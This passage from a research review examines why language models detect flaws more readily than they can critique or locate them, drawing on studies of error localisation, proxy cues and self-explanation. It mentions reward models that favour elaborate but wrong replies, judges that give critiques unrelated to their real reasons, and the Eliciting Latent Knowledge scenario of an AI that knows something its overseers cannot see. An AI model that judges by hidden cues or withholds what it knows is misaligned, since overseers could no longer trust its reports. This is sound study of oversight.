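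Finally, a model may need practice to treat a low probability as a sign of a flaw. *Reviser* (2026) describes small models that write by moving a cursor and can delete what they have written. When the researchers planted repeated tokens in web text, models trained on examples of self-correction gave deletion a probability of about 0.85, while a comparison model trained without them gave it zero. In their own writing, the trained models mostly deleted tokens that had been improbable when written, which fits the idea that a low probability can signal a flaw. But they had to learn to act on that signal, and their finished texts were no less repetitive.

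### Errors that look normal

If models judge text to be flawed because it is improbable, they should miss errors that many people make, since these are common in training text. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) come close to testing this in *M-GATE*. They had professional linguists write sentences in 30 languages, half with a grammatical error, and asked models whether each sentence had any grammar or spelling issues. They steered the linguists towards mistakes that native speakers and learners often make. In one Czech example, a verb meaning "to avoid" takes the wrong case because a near-synonym takes that case.

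Burkert and colleagues scored the verdicts from −1 to 1, where 0 means no better than chance. With each of 53 models at its best setting, the median was −0.02 and the highest score was 0.36. The models flagged only 45 per cent of the erroneous sentences. A sample of the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on other errors, which the researchers had not selected for difficulty.

We would expect this contrast if models accept errors that look normal. But Burkert and colleagues kept a sentence only if at least two of five test models misjudged it, and then chose the hardest of those, which partly explains the low scores. They selected the correct sentences in the same way, and models wrongly flagged many of them. They suggest that models accept these errors because they are common in training text, but they did not measure how common the errors were or how much probability models assigned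 to the sentences.

In most languages, the linguists found it harder to write correct sentences that models would reject than incorrect sentences that models would accept. This difference appeared before the final selection and is perhaps more telling, since it suggests that models have a real tendency to let errors pass.

However, models cannot be basing these verdicts only on how improbable a sentence is. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 to 0.18 when it used a high level of reasoning before answering. Reasoning lets a model recall which case a verb takes and apply the rule, even when the sentence looks normal. But Mistral Small 4's score fell by 0.28 when it reasoned first.

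### Training on mistakes followed by corrections

In a controlled experiment in 2024, Ye and colleagues tested what a model can learn about errors if it has never read one. They pretrained small models on computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each problem describes how some quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, depend on others, and the solution works them out one by one. All the arithmetic uses whole numbers below 23, so the hard part is choosing the right order. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

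The first models were trained only on correct solutions. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether the quantity the model had just named was ready to compute. The probe was right 99 per cent of the time over all quantities, but it detected only about 60 per cent of the model's mistakes. Because the probe seldom raises a false alarm, 60 per cent is still far above chance, but the drop is what one would expect if a model's own mistakes are harder for it to distinguish from correct steps than other errors are.

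So the model held the information needed for many verdicts without having seen any examples of errors, although a probe had to read it out. Using it to fix the mistakes was harder. The researchers let the probe interrupt the model, which then went back to the end of the previous sentence and tried again, up to ten times per problem. This raised accuracy only from 78 to 80 per cent on problems with 23 steps, where the training problems had at most 15.

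Ye and colleagues then pretrained models on "retry data". Before a correct step, they sometimes inserted a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a special token meaning "go back". When each step had a 50 per cent chance of such an error, accuracy on the same problems rose from 78 to about 95 per cent. The retry model was trained on the same number of tokens as the model without retry data, and therefore on fewer problems. Models trained with a 20 per cent chance of an inserted error still made few mistakes, going back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

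Adding the retry data later worked less well. LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts only a few extra parameters, did not teach models trained on error-free data to correct mistakes. Full fine-tuning did, but it took about as much training as using retry data from the start. Ye and colleagues conclude that models learn to detect errors almost automatically during ordinary training, but that correcting them is a separate skill that has to be learned from examples.

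This is the best evidence that a lack of examples can hold back one ability and not another, but the ability held back was not critique. The "go back" token gives no reason, so it is closer to a verdict followed by a new attempt. The models never had to explain, for example, that the backpacks depend on a number not yet calculated. Missed errors were also part of the problem, since the same procedure did significantly better with a perfect error detector than with the probe. Fake mistakes worked almost as well as real ones. Ye and colleagues made them by inserting a later step of the correct solution too early, which was sometimes not an error. The models may therefore have learned mainly not to skip steps.

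Later experiments with mistakes and corrections have had mixed results:

- *RetrySQL* (2025) continued the pretraining of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on turning questions into database queries. Correct examples alone raised accuracy by about 23 percentage points, and examples with mistakes and corrections raised it further.
- *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned three small models on multiplication and sudoku solutions with a wrong step, an exclamation that recognised the error, and the right step. As its title reports, the models did not learn to correct themselves. Giving the recognition and correction more weight in training made no significant difference.
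- *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) replaced a quarter, a half or all of a model's usual training updates with training on verified corrections. The model became better at predicting corrections it had not seen. But when it had to continue from an error itself, it reached the right answer less often than the model with the usual training.

The last result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a model can become more familiar with the text of corrections without getting better at making them. But the result comes from a small pilot, and it concerns repairing an error, which requires more than stating it.

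Tsui had more success, fine-tuning a Llama model on only 5,306 reasoning traces. Before fine-tuning, the model reached the right answer only 3 per cent as often when a wrong mathematical solution was planted in its own reply as when the same solution was in the user's message. Fine-tuning raised this to 65 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a habit of reconsidering rather than new facts about mathematical errors. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, had an even larger effect on average across 14 models. For this kind of failure, a lack of examples may have more effect on whether a model uses an ability than on whether it has that ability.

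### Twice as many verdicts as critiques in 2022

OpenAI found the verdict-critique gap in models trained on both tasks. For summarisation, Saunders and colleagues used 31,279 examples of verdicts and 15,277 of critiques. The difference may have favoured verdicts, but counting examples exaggerates it. A verdict example trains the model on one word, while a critique trains it on a sentence or more, so the model was probably trained on far more words of critique. Both kinds of example also came from the same labelling work, in which an answer counted as flawed if a labeller had written a critique of it.

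The synthetic tasks make the ratio an even less likely explanation. For these, the researchers used 100,000 verdicts and 50,000 critiques, again about two to one, yet the gap was positive for 3-SAT and negative for addition and the reading questions. The same imbalance in every task could have made verdicts somewhat better throughout, but it cannot explain why the gap changed direction.

A shortage of critiques in pretraining could still have made the models poor at critiquing at first. But models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, though never on this task, wrote critiques that Saunders and colleagues found surprisingly helpful. The model trained to write critiques produced helpful ones more often, though less often than people did. Training evidently improved its critiques, but after more than 15,000 examples it was still better at judging summaries than at critiquing them.

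## Can a model judge a whole text without finding the part that fails?

To critique a flawed answer, a model has to locate the faulty part, such as a failed clause or a wrong digit, but it doesn't have to do this to give a verdict. If models can judge answers without this localisation, they could give the right verdict and then blame the wrong part, however short the critique and however many critiques they had read in training.

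### Detecting an error without locating it

Computers have long used a *parity bit* to detect errors in transmitted data. The sender counts the ones in a block of, say, seven bits and adds an eighth bit that makes the number of ones even. If one bit flips on the way, the receiver counts an odd number of ones and detects the error. But a flip in any of the eight positions has the same effect, so the receiver can't determine which bit to correct.

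Locating the flip takes more check bits. The Hamming (7,4) code sends four data bits and three check bits, in positions 1 to 7. Each check bit makes the number of ones even in one group of four positions:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the sender transmits 0110011 and bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives the position of the flipped bit, 2 + 4 = 6. Three checks have eight possible results, one for each of the seven positions and one for "no error".

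The code is designed for at most one flipped bit. If bits 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the receiver identifies bit 5 as the error, although bit 5 did not flip. The receiver has correctly detected an error in the block but located it in the wrong place, much like a model that gives a correct verdict and an invalid critique.

Evidence of a flaw can also be spread thinly over a text. Suppose that half of all answers of a certain type are flawed, and that each sentence of a 20-sentence answer has some feature that is slightly more common in flawed answers than in good ones. The log-odds of a flaw are the logarithm of the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of no flaw. They start at 0, and if each sentence adds 0.2, the probability of a flaw after *n* sentences is

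1 / (1 + e^(−0.2*n*)).

One sentence alone gives a 55 per cent probability that the answer is flawed, and all 20 together give 98 per cent. Leaving out any one sentence lowers the total only slightly, to 97.8 per cent. A model could therefore judge that the answer is almost certainly flawed but be unable to quote a sentence that shows it, because each sentence is only weak evidence of a flaw.

The 98 per cent figure depends on the sentences being independent evidence. If the 20 sentences fell into four groups of five, and every sentence in a group repeated the same sign, there would be only four pieces of evidence and the probability would be 69 per cent. The figure also depends on how common flaws are. If only one answer in ten were flawed, 20 independent sentences would give a probability of 86 per cent.

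### Flaws that have no place

A wrong step in a proof can be found at a particular line. The summary of the Minecraft story left out the game, and that flaw isn't in any particular sentence, since every sentence could be true. Wrong emphasis is similar, because a summary may give most of its space to a side issue without containing a faulty sentence.

People who design proof checkers have to allow for solutions that fail as a whole, with no single passage to blame. The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tells the model to quote the exact text that contains an error, or to write "whole solution" if the solution as a whole fails at its task. For example, it might prove something other than what the question asked for, or cover only some of the required cases.

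When the flaw is an omission, failure to locate an error within the answer can't be what stops a model from critiquing it. A model can point out the missing game without finding a faulty sentence, but it must search the story for what the summary left out. It could skip that search and still judge the summary poor, for instance because the summary is vague.

Other flaws can be located only by looking outside the answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a solution to a school problem about eggs that multiplies the 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never calls for. Everything after that is correct, and all four equations hold. Wrong plans carried out correctly and misread questions solved correctly together made up 47.5 per cent of the failures in the training data. The detector in the experiment used signs within the solution, such as false equations and unused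 quantities. It gave the egg solution a 58 per cent probability of being wrong, which was below its threshold, so the solution passed. For flaws like this, a judge that ignores the question may get both the verdict and the location wrong.

A false statement can also be wrong as a whole. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHal-Loc*, had three language models mark the faulty words in 40 false medical statements that models had written. The three largely agreed with one another, but a human expert who reviewed 18 of the marked passages fully accepted only one. Most of the statements reversed the conclusion of the study they were about. According to one, the design of the thigh part of an artificial knee was decisive and that of the shin part was not, when the study had found the opposite. There is no particular word to correct here, but "the study found the opposite" would be a valid critique.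 So a critique does not always need a precise location, and a test that requires one can make a model look worse at stating flaws than it is.

### Can a judge find the error by bisection?

When a flaw has a specific location, bisection offers a simple argument against a deep divide between judging a text and locating its flaw. A judge that can handle partial texts can find the first error by repeated halving, which can also find a failed clause in 3-SAT. If one of 16 steps is wrong, the judge starts with the first eight, then reads the first four if it found an error or the first twelve if it didn't. Four verdicts narrow the search to one step. If each verdict is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the search succeeds about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

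A model that judges parts of a text well could therefore locate a flaw fairly well without any new ability. Asking it three times at each stage and taking the majority answer would raise the accuracy of each stage to 97 per cent and of the whole search to 89 per cent, if the three answers were independent. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a model that misjudges a text once is likely to misjudge it again.

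But bisection works only if the judge is as good on partial texts as on whole ones, and in both examples above it isn't. The receiver can't use the parity of the first four bits of a block, because the sender recorded a parity only for the whole block. With the 20 weakly suspicious sentences, the probability of a flaw is 88 per cent after ten sentences, 73 per cent after five, 60 per cent after two and 55 per cent after one. A judge that answers "flawed" whenever the probability is above 50 per cent will give that answer every time, and the search will end at the first sentence wherever the flaw is.

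Bisection also requires that a text count as good when cut off before the error and as flawed when cut off anywhere after it. A wrong step in a proof meets this condition, but an omission doesn't, because the first half of even a good summary leaves out whatever the second half supplies.

Finally, the error has to be visible when it occurs. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency in a line of reasoning may come well after the mistake that caused it. A judge that finds nothing wrong until the inconsistency appears will make the search miss the original mistake.

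Most experiments use a slower method and check the steps in order. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a judge of physics solutions sees the problem and the solution only up to the current step, and decides whether that step introduces the first real error. A judge with 90 per cent accuracy per step finds an error at step *k* with probability 0.9^*k*, which averages 46 per cent over the 16 possible positions. A faultless solution passes all 16 checks only 19 per cent of the time. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls the rejection of a correct step in a sound solution an "over-critical mistake", and notes that model judges differ in how readily they reject. One such rejection makes a step-by-step search give the wrong location.

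The 2022 tasks only partly support the localisation explanation. Critiques had to name a position in the addition, alphabetising and 3-SAT tasks, but of these three only 3-SAT had a positive gap, so the need to name a position cannot explain the gap by itself. The explanation also requires that the models judged the formulas by some overall impression, and nobody has shown that they did.

### How well models locate errors in reasoning

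The best-known early result on locating errors comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, closing brackets in the right order, a program marked the mistakes.

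The models did much worse than the people. GPT-4, the best of the five models, gave the right location (or correctly said that there was no mistake) for 39.8 per cent of the solutions when it read each one whole. This rose to 52.9 per cent when it judged the partial solution after every step. So the model could use verdicts on partial texts to locate errors, as in the bisection argument. But with step-by-step checking, models also reported many more mistakes in solutions that had none, as one would expect, since every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

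Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was, and the model replaced that step and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18 to 44 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 5 to 22 per cent when the model went back to a random step. They concluded that models struggle mainly to find mistakes rather than to correct them. However, the model only had to try again from a point where the reasoning was still sound, with the faulty step ruled out, and never had to explain what was wrong. The result shows that knowing the location helps a model correct its answer, but not that it enables the model to write a valid critique.

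It also does not show that the models could detect errors without locating them. Tyen and colleagues checked how well the reported mistakes predicted whether the final answer was wrong. On three of the five tasks, the mistakes GPT-4 reported after reading whole solutions predicted this less well than a rule that calls every answer wrong. That rule is hard to beat when 85 per cent of the answers are wrong, and the prompt had asked for a location rather than a verdict, but the results still give no sign that the models judged solutions well while locating mistakes poorly.

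These numbers are now out of date. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the test with models that reason before answering. OpenAI's o3 located the first error in 64 to 92 per cent of solutions, depending on the task, compared with 17 to 62 per cent for GPT-4. The benefit of reasoning training varied by task for two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On word sorting, the version with reasoning training scored 51 per cent and the version without it 3 per cent, but on shuffled objects they scored 84 and 83. Some models can now find reasoning errors in short, mechanical tasks.

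Models have more difficulty locating errors in their own solutions to hard problems. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time. If the final answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked where the first error was, so the model did not have to judge whether the solution was correct. In one condition, the steps were numbered and the model gave the number of the faulty one. In the other, the same solution appeared as continuous text and the model had to quote the words where the error began.

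The researchers then checked whether the text before the reported error was free of mistakes. It was in 65.5 per cent of cases when models gave a step number and 47.5 per cent when they quoted the error from a solution without numbered steps. Most of this gap came from unusable answers. Of the quotations, 26.9 per cent were unusable, mainly because they did not match the solution word for word, compared with 0.8 per cent of the step numbers. Among usable answers, the two rates were about 66 and 65 per cent. On solutions where both methods gave a usable answer, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the first error 25 per cent of the time with numbered steps and 30 per cent without. Numbering the steps therefore helped larger models a little to find the error, but it mostly helped models to report what they had found, since a model can appear to miss an error when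 it has only failed to copy the sentence exactly.

The scoring behind both percentages is lenient. A model that always blamed the first step would score 100 per cent, because no faulty text could come before it. The larger models' answers instead clustered around the right step. That step is uncertain, though, because the researchers relied on three Claude models to identify it, and all three agreed on only 68 per cent of the solutions.

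In one published example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines, and in step 3 it chose a method that does not give the distance. When told that its answer was wrong, it identified step 4, where it had applied the method, as the error. It rewrote the solution from step 4 with the same method and got another wrong answer. It then identified step 3 as the error, changed its approach and found the correct distance of 7.

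The same experiments contain a case where detection was the weaker ability. When Samanta and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to check its own solutions, it flagged only 21 per cent of the wrong ones but accepted 97 per cent of the right ones. When it was told that a solution was wrong, it placed the error later than the first one in only 30 per cent of the cases compared. The two figures are not directly comparable, because being told that there is an error makes the search easier and some of the other 70 per cent of answers were too early. Even so, it would be odd to describe this model as good at judging whole solutions and bad at finding the faulty part.

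### Separate scores for the verdict and the named error

Testing the localisation explanation directly requires both a verdict and a named error for the same answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides these for several sets of expert-checked solutions. One set has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a misleading one in which experts marked the first error. Another has difficult medical questions with answers that GPT-4 wrote and clinicians reviewed. Each model labelled each answer as flawed or not and described any errors. A Claude model then judged whether the description matched the experts'.

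| Questions | Model | Flawed answers flagged | Flawed answers where the named error matched | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| Science | o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Science | GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Medicine | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% | 5% |
| Medicine | o3-mini | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 48% | 30% | 2% |

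On the science questions, the models flagged so many correct solutions that some of their right verdicts must have been luck. The medical results are better evidence. o3-mini flagged none of the 62 correct answers, so it was not rejecting everything, but it rejected flawed answers more often than it named the error the experts had found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a larger gap, 24 percentage points, and also raised few false alarms.

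A model can get such a result by answering the question itself. The medical questions are multiple-choice, so a model that works out that the answer is C can reject a long argument for B without locating the error. To do this, it needs only the right answer for comparison, not evidence spread thinly through the text.

Recchia and colleagues also found that wrong conclusions make flaws easier to find. They gave models arguments about whether a computer program worked. When the conclusion was wrong, o3-mini identified the flaw 60 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when the conclusion was right but the reasons were bad. Human programmers showed almost the same drop, from 60 to 26 per cent. In both cases, the conclusion seems to have guided the search for the flaw.

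Models flag flawed texts more often than they name the right error, and part of that gap comes from the standard for a match. On the medical task, one clinician named the same error as the reference only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for o3-mini. On the science questions, a model given the correct solution alongside the flawed one still matched the experts' account of the first error in only 74 per cent of cases, so Claude's 65 per cent without that help compares well. On 95 questions about mathematical and scientific theorems, a model given the same help matched 93 per cent of the time, and o3-mini without it matched 75 per cent. The standard was clear enough there to show that o3-mini did fail to name many of the errors, though it had flagged 99 per cent of the flawed solutions.

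The newer proof results from Kong and colleagues suggest the same thing. But their stricter count requires both the right location and the right explanation, so we can't tell from it how often the model found the right line but misdescribed the problem.

### Detectors that flag a statement and point to the wrong words

Some medical software checks a model's statements by breaking them into parts and scoring each one. Developers often present these scores as an explanation of the verdict, since the part with the worst score should be the faulty one. To test this assumption, Chen and colleagues planted one error in each of 300 medical statements, for example by changing a drug or inventing a survival time, and ran four detectors that report the most suspicious part. Longer parts are more likely to contain the error by chance, so they compared each detector with a random choice among its own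 parts.

Three detectors did clearly better than chance. A simple one that compares each clause with the source ranked the planted error first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for a random clause. The exception was the researchers' own earlier system, which turns a statement into a knowledge graph, a set of linked pairs such as "drug treats disease". It succeeded in 39 per cent of cases, against 36 per cent by chance, which is not a significant difference. It did poorly because, for about 41 per cent of the statements, the graph contained nothing that overlapped the error. When the planted error was the word "Norway", for instance, the system extracted no pairs.

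Chen and colleagues conclude that detection and localisation are separate abilities, because the knowledge-graph system came second of five in detecting false statements. However, its average F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.609, while a detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on a test where half of the statements are false. The researchers also measured detection on different statements from those with planted errors. The study is therefore good evidence that a system may point to the wrong words, but not that a system can detect errors well and still fail to localise them. Most of the detectors are also special-purpose programs rather than chatbots asked to explain themselves.

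### Finding the faulty sentence and misjudging it

If models can judge a whole text but struggle to find the part that fails, they should rarely find that part and still misjudge the text. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, report that models often do. They tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair describe the same patient and differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. In one pair, the faulty note names the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* where the correct note names *Haemophilus influenzae*. The model saw one note at a time, quoted its evidence and then said whether the note contained an error.

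To get credit for a pair, a model had to flag the faulty note and accept the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average, mostly because they gave both notes in a pair the same verdict. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94 per cent of the faulty notes but also 93 per cent of the correct ones, and got both notes right in under 5 per cent of pairs.

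Zhang and Beheshti then looked at the pairs where a model had flagged both notes. On the largest test set, the evidence the models quoted from the faulty note overlapped the sentence containing the error 69 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.6 per cent for a randomly chosen sentence. On the three other sets, two of which come from *MedErrBench* (2026), the average ranged from 42 to 87 per cent. The models often found the right place but still could not tell the correct sentence from the wrong one.

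But a model can quote the faulty sentence without having located the error, because the prompt required every reply to quote some evidence, and a note's diagnosis is an obvious thing to quote whether or not it is wrong. In 38 per cent of these pairs, the models quoted the critical sentence from both notes, including the one where it was correct. The published shares imply that they quoted it from between 38 and 50 per cent of the correct notes overall, compared with about 70 per cent of the faulty ones. Correct notes are a fairer comparison than a randomly chosen sentence, and they leave a difference of 20 to 32 percentage points that depends on the error. So the models had some ability to locate errors, though much less than the 69 per cent figure suggests.

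All 15 models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers also ran GPT-5 mini on the largest test set, where it judged both notes in a pair correctly 42 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the best open model. They had only notes with a substituted sentence, so the study does not show how models handle a note that omits something, such as an allergy.

To judge the errors that were tested, a model has to know whether the bacterium fits the symptoms, and it can't learn that by finding the sentence that names the bacterium. A model without this knowledge will do badly on both the verdict and the critique, which is one possible reason for a small gap between them.

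## Can a judgement rest on something the model has no words for?

Even a model that finds the faulty sentence and has the knowledge to reject it may fail to write a valid critique, because its judgement may rest on something it cannot put into words. Saunders and colleagues give the everyday examples of telling cats from dogs and noticing that a smile looks inauthentic without being able to say why. A model might also learn to recognise labellers by their style.

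These examples differ in what the judge leaves unsaid:

- A careless labeller's style is a *proxy cue*, a feature that goes with flaws statistically but is not itself a flaw. A model that rejects answers because of their style has no flaw to state.
- Someone who finds a smile inauthentic is responding to something real in the face, but everyday language has no word for it.
- Words do exist for the differences between cats and dogs, and a vet could describe the muzzle and the pupils. Most people use such differences to tell the animals apart, but cannot report them.

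Any of these could produce a gap between a model's verdicts and its critiques. But if the model relies on a proxy cue, the gap does not show that it knows about a flaw and fails to express it.

### Verdicts that rest on proxy cues

Suppose two labellers each write half of the answers, and 80 per cent of the first labeller's answers are flawed, compared with 20 per cent of the second's. A model that recognises their styles can reject all of the first labeller's answers, accept all of the second's, and be right 80 per cent of the time. It does this without identifying any flaws, so it can only guess if asked for a critique.

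In the main 2022 test, the model wrote both answers, so it couldn't choose between them by recognising a labeller. The test with planted flaws is more exposed to this problem, because labellers wrote both the honest and the misleading answers. If the misleading answers tended to sound more confident, for instance, the flaw score could favour the honest ones even if the model hadn't detected the planted flaw. This might explain part of the gap in that test.

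Length and formatting are the best-known proxy cues. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested model judges on 23 answers that contained a list. They added a reworded copy of the list to each answer, which made it longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9 per cent of the time.

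A year later, in *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues tested reward models, which score replies during training. They paired correct replies with subtly wrong ones and varied the style of both. When the wrong reply had the more elaborate style, even leading reward models chose the correct one 46.6 per cent of the time on average, slightly worse than chance. All of these models are now old, and GPT-4's result suggests that stronger judges can resist at least crude padding.

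Researchers can rule out many proxy cues with minimally edited pairs, in which a good text and a flawed one differ only in the flaw. Both texts have the same length, layout and author, so a judge that relies on those cues will give them the same verdict. A model that rejects everything by the careless labeller judges 80 per cent of ordinary answers correctly, but it would misjudge one text in every such pair.

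Zhang and Beheshti's clinical notes come in pairs of this kind. Gemma 3-4B flagged almost every note, so it would have looked like an excellent judge if tested only on the faulty ones. The pairs showed that its verdicts hardly depended on whether a note contained the error, but they did not show whether it was relying on a cue.

An edit can also introduce its own cue. If a researcher replaces a drug with an unsuitable one, the wording may become less probable, and a judge could reject the sentence for sounding odd without knowing what either drug does. One control is to make an equally large edit that leaves the text correct.

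People can also be unaware of the cues they use. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they did not mention its position. A model that relied on a proxy cue could likewise write a plausible critique unrelated to how it reached its verdict.

### Properties that have no name

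More worryingly, a model might detect something real that people have no concept for. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that it still appears to be there. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but people watching the video see nothing wrong. The report is about how to train the system to tell them. One difficulty is that the system's internal concepts may not match human ones, so it might have no simple way to express what it knows in human language.

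A model checking a proof or program might similarly detect a kind of defect that nobody has named. But people can describe many things that have no name. Programmers could explain that two processes were each waiting for the other before anyone called this a deadlock. So a missing word may only make the critique longer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Some perceptions are hard to describe. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who had described a bank robber's face were later worse at recognising it than people who had not, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. The analogy with language models is loose, because models often judge better when they write out their reasoning.

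People can convey a property that has no name by collecting examples of it and naming it. Psychologists, for instance, use the term "Duchenne smile" for a smile that also tightens the muscle around the eyes. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to a language model in a similar way. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents that word. The training examples contained requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and replies that had the intended property.

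The researchers taught the model seven words in this way, for properties such as flattery, incorrectness and being only one sentence long. On average, using one of the new words moved the model's replies 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

They then asked the model what the new words meant, although they had never trained it on definitions. To test a definition, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the replies changed in the same way. On average, the longer definitions produced 83 per cent of the intended change, compared with 25 per cent for the model's first one-word synonym. The model could therefore often describe a property it had learned only from examples, but it needed more than one word to do so.

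Some of the descriptions failed, or worked for models but not for people:

- One new word made the model overuse "like", so that it made up about 9 per cent of the text. The model's own definition of this word produced only 32 per cent of the change. The property is easy to state in English, so a lack of vocabulary can't be the reason.
- For the word that meant incorrect answers, one definition mentioned incoherent replies, truncated sentences and missing words, but not factual errors. People who read it would expect nonsense rather than mistakes.
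- In an informal test, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter replies.

Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" "machine-only synonyms". If a critique used such words, another model might act on it correctly even if a person could not understand it.

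The experiment only partly answers the worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, because people already had words for all seven properties. The researchers came closer to a property without a name when they taught the model a word for replies that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability to. But people still chose that property and taught it to the model, whereas a critic has to tell people about a property it already uses. The model also learns only to read the new words, not to write them, so a critic could not yet use them.

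### Rules that models follow but fail to state

If a model uses a property that has a common name but can't state it, the cause must be something other than a lack of vocabulary. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* with a dataset called ArticulateRules. The model sees short strings of words or numbers, each labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". It has to label a new string and, in a separate task, state the rule. The label is like a verdict and the rule is like the reason for it, although a string labelled "False" isn't flawed.

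The researchers used 15 kinds of small edits to check whether a model was following the rule or only a similar one. If the rule required the word "paris", for example, they changed it to "parisian". If the second word had to be "fire", they moved "fire" to the end.

Each model was then asked to state the three rules it applied best. GPT-3 was correct 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 72 per cent. When the models only had to choose between a correct and an incorrect statement of the rule, GPT-4 was always right and GPT-3 did no better than chance. So GPT-4 was better at recognising a correct statement than at writing one.

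The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten rules with more than 90 per cent accuracy, including on edited strings. When they asked it to state the rules, it failed in all 200 attempts. They then trained it further on correct statements, but it still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly, and its accuracy exceeded 15 per cent on only one.

The model seems to use a property it cannot report, but that property may not be exactly the intended rule. When the researchers left all edits that added Markdown formatting out of the training data, the resulting model stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on those edits for only three of the ten rules. It may have learned to handle particular edits rather than learning the rule itself. This is less of a problem because the researchers also accepted statements other than the intended rule if they described the model's behaviour well.

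GPT-4's success is also ambiguous, because the labelled examples were still in the prompt when it stated the rule. It could have worked out the rule from them, as any reader could, without knowing how it had chosen its own labels. Sherburn and colleagues therefore consider good performance on the test necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

Betley, Bao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by questioning models without any examples in the prompt. One model fine-tuned to write insecure code described its own code as insecure, although its training data contained no such description. This is evidence that models can report some properties they have learned only by example. But the model's description is closer to a verdict on all of its code than to a critique of a particular program.

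### How the Jacobian lens finds what a model could say

All of these experiments tested models from the outside. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tried to find out what a model can report by examining its internal activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called the Jacobian lens.

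A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the activation, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix *W* to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Activations in the middle layers cannot be read off so directly, because later layers will still change them. The lens estimates which words they would lead to:

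1. Calculate how a small change to the activation at one layer would change the final activation, both for the same token and for all later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix *J* for the layer. (A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change.)
3. Multiply a particular activation *h* by *J*, rescale the result, and multiply by *W*. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
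4. Rank the tokens by their scores.

For example, suppose that *h* is just two numbers, (3, 1), and that there is no rescaling. If the combined matrix *WJ* has the row (2, 0) for "error" and (0, 1) for "fine", the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 1 = 1, so "error" ranks first. Each row is a pattern associated with one token, and the score measures how strongly the activation contains that pattern.

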